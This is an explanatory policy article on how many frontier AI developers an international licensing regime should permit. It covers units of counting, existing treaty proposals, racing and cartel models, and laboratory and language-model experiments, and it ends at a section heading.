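# How many frontier AI developers an international licensing regime should permit

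## What an international licence would cover and who counts as one developer

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Under an international licensing regime, states would agree on common rules about who may train AI systems above a stated threshold, and an organisation would need a licence to do so. The licensee might be a company, a state project or a consortium. States could cap the number of licensees, or they could publish entry criteria and license every applicant that meets them.

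No international licensing regime for frontier AI exists as of December 2026. Researchers, companies and some governments have proposed parts of one, and their proposals would permit very different numbers of frontier developers: none, a single international project, a handful of firms, or as many as can follow the rules.

### What a licence permits

Proposals usually set the threshold in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are roughly single additions or multiplications. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that 10²⁶ FLOP had become the usual threshold for extra government scrutiny. OpenAI's GPT-4 took about a fifth of that. Compute is only a proxy for danger, but a developer knows the size of a training run before it starts, whereas the model's abilities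 often become clear only after training or even after release.

An organisation without a licence would normally remain free to train smaller models and to buy access to licensees' larger ones. It could not start a training run above the threshold, whether on its own chips or rented ones. Enforcement would depend heavily on controlling access to chips. Belfield would let only developers who submit to oversight acquire enough advanced chips for a frontier run, and would deny such chips to states whose domestic rules an international agency had not certified.

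A development licence differs from approval of a single model, though the word "licensing" often covers both. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, divides the making of a frontier system into three stages (assembling the hardware, training the model and deploying it) and points out that a government could require a separate licence at each. Model approval belongs to the last stage. The United States came close to it in June 2026, when federal officials, without a new law, in effect limited how Anthropic could deploy its Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. These restrictions applied to the release of particular models and not to the companies' right to train the next, so they were not licensing in the sense that matters for counting developers, although *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible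 Innovation, calls them a de facto licensing scheme.

Smith favours acting before deployment because another country could steal a powerful model trained on a badly secured computing cluster before any regulator has looked at it. The thief would need to copy only the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Belfield describes an intermediate option, in which regulators approve each large training run in advance, much as they already do for rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A regime could combine all of these. But a regulator who approves models or runs could approve fifty from one company or one each from fifty companies, so a limit on the number of developers has to apply to organisations.

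### Rules for models and rules for organisations

Lawyers call this the choice between model-based and entity-based regulation. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the fullest case for the entity-based approach. Its main example of model-based regulation is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. In September 2024, the month the governor vetoed it, OpenAI released o1, which gained much of its ability from computation at the time of use, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold, yet it beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

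Measuring training compute also requires deciding whether to count failed runs and the computation that produced synthetic training data, and whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan think these questions have many possible answers, and that a developer with an interest in staying under the threshold will pick the ones that lower its total.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would look at the organisation's spending instead. In their sample wording, a "covered frontier developer" is anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare regulating AI to regulating banks rather than drugs. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory, so regulators can judge drugs product by product. A failure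 inside a bank can make a sound financial product risky overnight, and they think a widely deployed AI system is more like a financial product in this respect.

The obvious way to avoid a spending test is to split the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the law already has remedies, such as the common-control tests in banking regulation, which look at who controls a firm and not just at whose name is on it. They add that evasion would be easy to notice in an industry with so few companies. That seems right within one country, but the approach would work less well in a treaty, because the parties would need a shared definition of control that also fits state laboratories with no shareholders. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that rules for large developers will miss dangerous abilities if these spread to cheap models well behind the frontier.

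A development licence mixes the two approaches, because the size of a training run determines whether a licence is needed, and an organisation holds it. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a similar hybrid, which would place duties on any developer that has trained at least one model above 10²⁶ FLOP. They call it a sensible intermediate step but say it keeps some of the drawbacks of a compute threshold.

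### One training run, counted five ways

If the licence attaches to an organisation, the regime still has to define what counts as one organisation. In Smith's example, a single model would require three licences across two firms. Microsoft would need one for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train the model there and another to deploy it.

A hypothetical case with three partners shows why it is hard to decide who counts as one developer. A company designs a model and directs its training. Its cloud partner, in the same country, owns 30 per cent of the company and supplies two data centres. A laboratory funded by a second state supplies a third data centre and some of the researchers, and receives a copy of the finished weights. All three work on a single training run above the threshold.

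| Unit of counting | Licensees | What decides the count |
|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 or 3 | One if only the organisation directing the run needs a licence, three if every participant does |
| Corporate group | 2 or 3 | Two if the treaty sets control at a quarter of the shares, three if it sets control at a half |
| State | 2 | The company and its cloud partner share a country; the laboratory belongs to another |
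| Joint project | 1 | The consortium holds the licence, however many members it has |
| Data centre | 3 | Each site needs its own licence, whoever uses it |

So a treaty that allowed "two developers" would permit this run under some definitions and forbid it under others. Each unit also leaves something out. If states are the unit, rival companies in one country share a single licence, and the treaty doesn't cover how they compete with each other. If joint projects are the unit, a ten-member consortium counts the same as a single firm. If data centres are the unit, the count gives a good deal of information about where weights might leak but very little about who decides what to train, since one site can host several developers and one developer can use several sites.

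The spending test can also fail in this case. Suppose the company spends $700 million in the year, the cloud partner $250 million and the laboratory $200 million. Their combined $1.15 billion is over the $1 billion threshold, but none of them reaches it alone. Even if a regulator counted the company and its cloud partner together, their total would be only $950 million. A common-control test would therefore let all three through. Ball and Ramakrishnan refer to related entities "acting in concert", and a treaty would need similar wording.

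The number of developers can also change over time. During the training run, one organisation directs the work. Afterwards the laboratory has the weights, and if it also has the chips and staff to continue alone, it becomes a second frontier developer without having been licensed as one.

For rivalry and restraint, the most useful unit to count is probably the organisation, or group under common control, that can decide on its own what to train and when to stop. For theft, the unit is each place that holds the weights, and for the balance between countries, it is the state. A treaty could record all three counts, but negotiators would still have to specify which one the cap applied to.

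### How many developers existing proposals would allow

The strictest proposal would permit no frontier developers for now. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) make it in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that regards AI much smarter than people as a likely cause of human extinction. Under the agreement, which the United States and China would lead, nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Some existing models already exceed the upper limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues reject licensing because they think nobody, including regulators, yet knows how to make AI much smarter than people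 safe, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is too high. The halt would last until someone solves that safety problem, which could take decades.

Two proposals would permit only one developer, though each needs a qualification. The philosopher William MacAskill sketches the first in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. A group of democracies would found the project, with 52 per cent of the votes for the United States, and members would ban frontier training outside it. MacAskill wants a monopoly, even a short one, so that the project can slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking it. He wants several governments in charge so that no single country controls the result. He holds the view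 tentatively and lists bureaucracy and concentrated power among his main doubts. The project could contract the work out to one or more companies, and MacAskill gives Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples, so a single project might involve three companies. It would also be the only developer only if countries outside it stopped frontier training too. The plan offers those countries equity and trade in return, and MacAskill concedes that China is less likely to take part than in a project under the United Nations.

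Belfield's version is a partnership between the United States, its allies and private firms. It would start with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects. He expects frontier training runs to become too expensive for all but the richest companies and states, and thinks a joint project would be safer, more secure and more legitimate than leaving them to technology giants or single governments. He would leave agreements with adversaries until last. Until then, the partnership would be the only developer among the allies, but not necessarily the only one in the world.

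The earlier steps in the same paper would leave several developers in place, with national regulators supervising the companies and an international agency monitoring the regulators. Belfield thought in 2024 that such a system could focus on the five to ten biggest companies, because training at that scale needs huge, visible and expensive infrastructure. He was estimating how many companies could afford to take part, not proposing a cap. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, the number of developers likewise depends on how many meet the entry criteria.

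The open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* proposes an international limit on the compute used for any given model, with no cap on the number of developers. Governments would lower the limit over time as better algorithms achieve more with the same compute. The limit is meant to stop capabilities from escalating unchecked while keeping the benefits of AI.

Scholars have not settled on one of these. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) compared an international monopoly, a non-proliferation regime and a regime based on verification, in which parties check whether the others keep the rules. They concluded it was too soon to tell which was most feasible.

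### The frontier and diplomacy in late 2026

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest publicly available models at the end of 2026. Chinese developers are some months behind. Scher and colleagues put the gap at around six months in 2025, and guessed that the next country was a couple of years behind China. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that American firms mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese firms seek wide adoption of cheaper, open ones. This difference matters because a licence on training binds the developer of an open model but not the people who download it.

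Existing frontier AI regulation is domestic. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws, and Congress has considered federal bills, but none had become law by early December. The White House and some leading companies have also made a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Londono (2026) broadly welcomed in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*.

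OpenAI has called for an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing and a possible oversight body.

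The same month, the United States and China agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The American side expects to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the US Treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They still disagreed on wider rules, and Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

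Governments negotiating a licensing treaty would need to know how each additional licensee would affect the pressure on the others to cut back on safety, the chance that an agreed slowdown holds, the inspectors' workload, the damage from an accident or theft, and who ends up with power over the technology. They would also have to decide whether to fix the number of licensees in the treaty or let entry criteria determine it.

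## How the number of licensees changes the pressure to cut safety

Racing means developing AI faster, or with fewer precautions, than a developer would choose without rivals. One argument for issuing few licences is that fewer rivals would race less. Nobody has observed a race between licensed frontier developers, so the evidence comes from mathematical models and a few experiments with simplified games. In the models, researchers set out what each developer could win or lose and work out how careful it would be.

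### A race in which precautions cost points

Much of the later work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

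The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with risk-taking. If μ is 1, a team that drops all its precautions can overtake a rival however far behind it is in ability. If μ is 6, dropping them makes up for only a sixth of the largest possible gap in ability.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. The variable e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the teams do not mind who wins, and when e is 1, they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

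In the simplest version no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Suppose every team has chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering it by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, so the difference is es. The expected gain from the cut is therefore εes/μ. The cost arises when the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n. In that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε, so the expected cost is ε/n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the cost:

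es/μ = 1/n, which gives s = μ/(en)

The risk of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), as long as there are at least two teams and μ is below en. If μ is higher than en, every team takes full precautions and the risk is zero.

A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so its own carelessness will probably do no harm. Adding teams therefore reduces the expected harm from a small cut in a team's safety, but doesn't change the benefit to that team. With e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 50 per cent for two teams, 67 per cent for three, 75 per cent for four and 80 per cent for five. The third team adds 17 percentage points and the fifth adds 5. If real races behaved like this, the choice between two and three licences would matter much more than the choice between eight and ten.

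In the model, risk increases most when the number of teams goes from one to two. A lone team gains nothing by cutting precautions, so it takes every precaution and the risk is zero. This zero risk is the model's least believable result, because a real monopolist could still be careless, overconfident or short of money.

### When more teams make the race safer

The result changes if each team knows its own capability but nobody else's. A team with capability x then chooses a level of precaution s = x/(en − e + 1), or full precautions if this exceeds 1. Less capable teams take more risk, but never enough to overtake a more capable one, so the most capable team always wins.

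In a third version, every team knows every team's capability, and the winner's safety depends on Δ, its lead over the runner-up. To overtake, the runner-up would have to be less safe than the leader by Δ, which stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full precautions if Δ is larger than e. More teams reduce the average lead, which is μ/(n + 1) for n teams.

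With enmity at 0.5, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 6 | Five teams, μ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8.1% | 18.7% |

The exception is in the middle row, where five teams are safer than two when μ is 6 and capabilities are private. With two teams, a team cuts precautions only if its capability is below 1.5, which has a one in four chance of happening. With five teams, the cut-off rises to 3, so each team has an even chance of cutting precautions. But the most able team wins, so the winner cuts precautions only if every team is below the cut-off. The chance of that is 1 in 16 with two teams and 1 in 32 with five. Even then, the winner is usually close to the cut-off, and closer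 when there are more teams, so the average risk in those cases is a third with two teams and a sixth with five.

At this level of enmity, the two risks are equal, at about 5 per cent, when μ is about 3.8. At full enmity, they are equal, at 2.5 per cent, when μ is about 7.3. The reversal therefore happens where the race is already fairly safe. To rely on it, a regulator would need to know how much speed developers gain by skipping precautions, how much they mind losing to one another, and what they know about each other's progress. Nobody has measured μ or e for frontier AI, and it is hard to see how anyone could before the race ends.

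It is easier to judge what developers know about each other's capabilities. They can test each other's released models but can hide unreleased ones. A licensing regime would probably make capabilities more public, since inspectors would test models and governments would want to see the results. That would move the race towards the bottom row, where extra teams always add risk. Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge is the most useful way to change the number of teams. They would divide teams only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could not find out each other's capabilities.

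Reducing enmity between teams can lower the risk, as reducing their number does. In the simplest version the risk depends on e multiplied by n, so four teams with enmity of 0.5 are as dangerous as two with enmity of 1. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) considers a pledge by every developer to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes, which reduces both what the winner keeps and what the losers have to fear. With five firms, public capabilities, full enmity and μ = 1, the risk is 83 per cent. If the firms pledge half the winnings to causes they value 60 per cent as much as keeping the money, effective enmity falls from 1 to 0.625 by the formula of Bova and colleagues, and the risk falls to 73 per cent. Cutting the field from five firms to two, with no pledge, would lower it to 67 per cent.

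### Races with rounds, budgets and a choice to enter

In the 2013 model each team chooses only once, so, as *Racing to Ruin* (2026) points out, teams cannot watch each other and coordinate as they go. Timing can strongly affect whether firms race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two equally advanced firms both pause if their capabilities are only slightly ahead of safety research, but race if those capabilities are far ahead.

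*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Careful firms bear a safety cost in each round. Careless firms avoid this cost and move faster (1.5 times as fast in the main example), but they risk a setback that wipes out all their earnings. Over time, firms copy whichever strategy earns the most.

When the final prize is close and much larger than earnings along the way, carelessness spreads at some levels of setback risk even though all firms would do better if all were careful. In two-team races, this happens when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. For N teams, the upper limit is 1 − 1/(N × H × v), where v is the speed advantage and H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. The upper limit is therefore 88 per cent for three teams, 92 for four and 94 for five, while the lower limit stays the same. So if carelessness carried an 85 per cent chance of a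 setback, firms would learn to be careful in two-team races and careless in three-team races. Han and colleagues attribute this to a larger group being more likely to include at least one careless firm, which then wins. As in the simplest version of the 2013 model, the third team makes more difference than the fourth or fifth.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes to speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as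 well try to win.

More computing power per firm always brings AGI sooner. In a market below the same critical size, it can also make AGI safer, because firms spend some of it on safety, but in a larger market it adds to the danger. A regime that set the number of licensees and their compute separately could therefore get both wrong. The effect of an extra licensee also depends on who it is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project could improve outcomes in some conditions, and according to UChicago Harris it would encourage private developers to be more careful too.

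*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a similar race numerically. The race begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety and decides how much of the rest to use for making models more capable.

| Labs | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
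|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule on speed | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Labs go faster as their number grows because each takes account of a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more rivals from whom it could win the prize. The effect stops at four labs only because by then they have no compute left to move into capability research.

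These figures are much less certain than they look. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then adjusted the strength of competition until three labs chose to spend half their compute on capability research. The row for three labs is therefore an assumption, and only the other rows are results. Those results also assume that a given speed is equally dangerous however many labs there are. If each lab instead added a fixed amount of danger of its own, labs might slow down a little as rivals joined, but the total risk would still rise with each lab added, from one to five.

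In Gan's model, the number of labs stops mattering if every lab immediately publishes everything it learns about making models more capable. None can then get ahead, and all slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with the 2013 finding that information is dangerous, because that finding is about knowing that a rival is close behind, which encourages a lab to hurry. Having the rival's methods, by contrast, removes the lead that both were chasing. Licensees could share findings among themselves, though any delay would bring back part of the race, and the findings could reach developers outside the regime.

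All these models fix the number of developers in advance. In an all-pay contest, where losers also pay for their efforts, teams can decide whether to enter. Suppose a team that invests x wins with probability ax/(b + X), where X is all teams' total investment, a is the team's best possible chance of winning and b measures how hard the research is. If the prize is worth 1 and each unit of investment costs c, the team breaks even when X equals a/c − b. A team that wants to maximise its chance of winning, and only has to avoid an expected loss, will keep investing until X reaches that point.

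With a = 0.8, b = 2 and c = 0.1, the first team breaks even when total investment reaches 6. A rival whose costs are a quarter higher would break even at 4.4, so once the first team has invested 6, the rival would lose money by investing any amount and stays out. Two teams take part only if they are equally competitive or the stronger one cares about profit and invests less. A cap of five licences might therefore have no effect, because fewer than five organisations would want one. But teams in the contest make no choice about safety, and the contest usually has a single entrant, whereas several developers compete at today's frontier.

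### Experiments with people and language models

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 participants in 172 pairs who played a race online. Each player was a company that chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the company forward one step, while an unsafe one moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. After five rounds, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round. The company in front won a prize of 100 units, but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of unsafe choices it had made, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

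The researchers had predicted that players would play more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but they found no difference. Players' willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices either.

Among players who were level with their rival and had just made a safe choice, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just made an unsafe one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than players who were ahead, but this result was weaker and depended on how the researchers analysed the data. Fernández Domingos and Han planned both analyses only after seeing that their original predictions had failed.

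Every player had exactly one rival, so the experiment did not test the number of competitors, but it does suggest how that number could matter. If each rival has a 20 per cent chance of making an unsafe choice in a given round, a player with four rivals has a 59 per cent chance of seeing at least one. A larger race also has more players who are behind. But people might react less to one careless rival out of four than to a careless only rival. Companies with boards, lawyers and thousands of staff might also react differently from individuals playing for small sums.

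In a related project, *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) varied the number of players, but used language models instead of people. They ran 180 races with three, four or five players, for a total of 6,120 decisions. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, made unsafe choices 16.2 per cent of the time with three players, 26.8 per cent with four and 21.9 per cent with five. The newer GPT-5.4-nano did so 83.7, 87.0 and 84.0 per cent of the time. Neither model became steadily less safe as the group grew, and the difference between the models was far larger than any effect of group size.

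This is weak evidence against the theoretical models, because adding companies also changed the payoffs. All the companies shared a fixed benefit of 4 units per round, and safe development cost each of them 1 unit. If everyone was safe, each company gained 0.33 units per round with three companies, broke even with four and lost 0.2 units with five. The instructions also grew longer, and no two-company races had the same setup. Pham and colleagues therefore do not treat the results as an effect of group size.

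It is also unclear how well language models understand such a game. When the researchers tested another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. Instructing models to have a risk-seeking personality instead of a cautious one also raised their rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points.

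### If the licence enforces a minimum level of safety

If licences came with safety requirements, the number of developers would have less effect on the risk. In the simplest version of the 2013 model, with e = 1 and μ = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2 when there is no rule. If the licence enforces a minimum of 0.9, every team chooses 0.9, and the risk is 10 per cent whether there are two teams or twenty. The teams would still prefer less safety than the rule requires, and five teams would prefer less than two would.

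A weaker minimum of 0.4 would leave the two teams at 0.5 but raise the five teams from 0.2 to 0.4. The risk would then be 50 per cent with two teams and 60 per cent with five, so the difference would shrink from 30 percentage points to 10. The number of licensees affects racing only to the extent that competition would leave them above the minimum anyway, or that they can evade it.

Evasion of a safety rule is a serious problem because inspectors cannot measure s, which in the model is the probability that nothing goes wrong. They can check whether a developer has run certain tests, secured its computers or spent a certain amount on safety research. They would find it much harder to tell whether its staff spent enough time investigating a strange result before starting the next training run. If a rule covered only what inspectors can see, developers would have a reason to cut other safety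 work, and a stronger reason if they had more rivals.

Developers can also respond by going faster. When Gan makes all three labs spend 25 per cent of their compute on safety instead of 5 per cent, they raise their spending on capability research from 50 per cent to the remaining 75. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 54 per cent, but adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4 per cent. Labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive. If each month of it produced 25 per cent more knowledge, the risk would fall to 63 per cent at the old speed, but only to 66 per cent at the speed the labs would choose.

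Gan applies this to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed and no penalties. Gan concludes that the accord could lower the risk through more safety work but would not slow the race.

The effect of a minimum safety requirement also depends on which company must meet it. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In the model, a weak requirement on the specialist alone can make the final product less safe than no requirement would. A training licence avoids this problem because it applies to the company that builds the general-purpose system.

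### Competing to be safer

In most of these models, a developer benefits from being careful only by avoiding a disaster or setback. In practice, customers may also prefer a safer product, and a company that finds a dangerous fault in a rival's product has a strong incentive to publicise it. Both are arguments for having more licensees.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider of an AI system and several firms that build products on it. Competing on safety leads these firms to invest more in it, but competition also lowers the profits that pay for the investment. Tougher competition can therefore reduce total safety investment. These firms use a frontier model rather than train one, so the result may not apply to frontier developers.

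Competition among frontier developers should improve everyday reliability much more than it reduces the risk of a disaster, which is the risk an international licence would mainly be meant to control. A business will notice if a model leaks its data or makes costly mistakes, and may move to a competitor. But it can't easily tell that one developer's next training run has a 2 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe and another's has a 1 per cent chance. It also has little reason to pay extra for the safer one, since almost all the benefit would go to other people.

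Exposure by rivals has a similar limit, because outsiders can test a released model but cannot see inside a training run. Han and colleagues include a chance that a careless firm is caught and loses its earnings for that round. This helps in a long race with a distant prize. In their two-team example, firms that start out careful and then copy their rival do better than careless ones once the risk of a setback is above 25 per cent. An even chance of being caught in each round lowers that threshold to 17 per cent. In a short race for a huge prize, the threshold stays at 78 per cent even when careless firms can be caught, because losing one round's earnings is trivial compared with winning.

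A regulator that could suspend a licence would change this, since a suspended developer might lose the race. More licensees would then mean more experts looking for violations that could get a rival's licence suspended. It would also mean more companies with a reason to make false or trivial complaints, and the regulator would have to investigate every complaint.

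## How many licensees can keep an agreed slowdown

Even if every licensee would rather see all of them slow down than all of them race, each may do best by carrying on while the others slow down. An agreement to pace, which means holding the growth of capabilities to a speed that safety work can match, has to withstand this temptation. Most of the race models treat caution as a one-time choice. Under an agreement that runs for years, licensees could respond to what the others had done, so a firm that broke it would risk losing the others' restraint.

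### Patience and the size of the group

Economists worked out the basic condition for cartels. Suppose n equal firms share a total profit of 1 in each period, so each earns 1/n. A firm that breaks the agreement takes the whole profit once. The others then stop cooperating for good, and nobody earns anything again. Let δ be the value a firm places today on one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping the agreement is worth

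(1/n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = (1/n)/(1 − δ)

Breaking it is worth 1. The firm therefore keeps the agreement only if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

To keep an agreed slowdown, two firms need a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.5, five need at least 0.8 and ten need at least 0.9. A firm may have a low δ because it is impatient or because it expects the agreement to collapse soon anyway.

The condition depends heavily on how much a firm gains from a breach and how long the breach stays hidden. In a market where firms choose how much to produce and the price adjusts, a firm that breaks the agreement takes only part of its rivals' profit, and every firm still earns something after the agreement ends. With a linear demand curve, the minimum δ is then (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n), which rises more slowly with n. If a firm can instead take the whole profit and hide the breach for T months, the first condition becomes δᵀ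 ≥ 1 − 1/n, with δ now measured by the month.

| Firms | Minimum δ if a breach takes everything | Minimum δ if firms choose output | Longest hidden breach the agreement survives, if monthly δ is 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 13.5 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 7.9 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 5.6 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 4.4 months |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 2.1 months |

Adding a third firm changes δ far more than adding a tenth. The last column is less favorable to a regime with many licensees, because going from five to ten still halves the time available to notice a breach.

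Equal shares are another strong assumption. A firm with a share s of the profit needs a δ of at least 1 − s, so the agreement holds only if δ is high enough for the smallest firm. Three licensees with 45, 45 and 10 per cent of the profit need as much patience as ten equal ones, provided the smallest could take the whole market. A laboratory far behind the frontier probably couldn't, at least not quickly.

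The condition also assumes that a breach is profitable only until the other firms discover it. If a breach won the whole market permanently, no amount of patience would prevent it, even with two firms, and only the danger of breaching could deter it. Suppose a firm that breaks away causes a disaster with probability p and otherwise takes all future profit, while keeping to the slowdown carries no risk. The firm keeps to the slowdown only if p is at least 1 − 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two firms and 80 per cent for five.

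Where the condition holds, firms could cooperate, but each also has to believe that the others will. If a firm gives each rival a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word, it will put the chance that every rival does so at 95 per cent when there are two firms, 81 per cent when there are five and 63 per cent when there are ten.

### Experiments with small markets

In laboratory markets, people play firms and earn money according to their profits. If they all hold back output, the price stays high and the group does well, but each can gain by producing more. *Two are few and four are many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) compared markets with two to five firms. Pairs held back output more than groups of four did, and more of their markets became collusive.

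Long practice helps pairs collude more than it helps larger groups. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran experimental markets for 1,200 periods. Pairs gradually learned to collude, but no four-firm market became permanently collusive. Average output in the four-firm markets stayed above the level that theory predicts when each firm maximises its own profit.

Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier results with two new experiments on 368 people. Collusion fell when the number of firms rose from two to three, and again from three to four, a difference that earlier research had not established.

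Licensees would be able to talk to each other, which many of these experiments forbid. *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion* (Fonseca and Normann, 2012) found that communication raised profits for every number of firms tested, with the largest gains in medium-sized markets. Two firms can often collude without talking. The experiments without communication therefore probably understate how well three or four licensees could keep an agreement, although laboratory subjects, unlike licensees, can talk without lawyers listening.

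Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, challenge the usual reading of these results, because adding a firm to a standard experimental market also changes what each firm gains by colluding and by cheating. They measure the incentive to collude as the gain from colluding divided by the further gain from cheating on colluders. In the standard market, this ratio is 0.89 with two firms and 0.64 with four. They ran that market with 96 people and found the familiar result. They then gave 264 others a version in which the ratio was 0.64 with two, three or four firms, and the number of firms had no effect on average output or profit. Two-firm markets did produce more very collusive choices and more very competitive ones.

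Hanaki and Masiliūnas cite a similar result from a 1988 study by Isaac and Walker, in which people could contribute to a shared fund. Contributions fell when groups grew from four to ten people, but not when the researchers kept each person's return from a contribution the same.

For a licensing regime, this suggests that an extra licensee weakens the agreement by making a breach more tempting, and that penalties or shared revenue could offset that temptation. If the treaty doesn't change incentives, the number of licensees still matters, because each licensee's share of the reward for restraint normally shrinks as others join. The experiments lasted only 20 rounds and had at most four firms, so they provide little evidence on whether nine licensees are worse than six.

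### Why research is harder to pace than prices are to fix

Customers and rivals can usually see a price, but a company can train a model for months before outsiders learn how capable it is. A price cut also stops being profitable once others match it, whereas a developer that breaks a slowdown may keep its lead after the others start racing again, especially if its model helps to build the next one.

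Retaliation is also more dangerous among licensees than in a price cartel. A price war costs the firms money but benefits their customers, and the firms can end it. Licensees that punish a breach by racing add to the danger that the slowdown was meant to reduce, so a firm might doubt that its rivals would carry out the threat. However, the fear of disaster if the slowdown fails gives each developer a reason for restraint that was absent from the cartel experiments.

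### A model of two firms and a safety threshold

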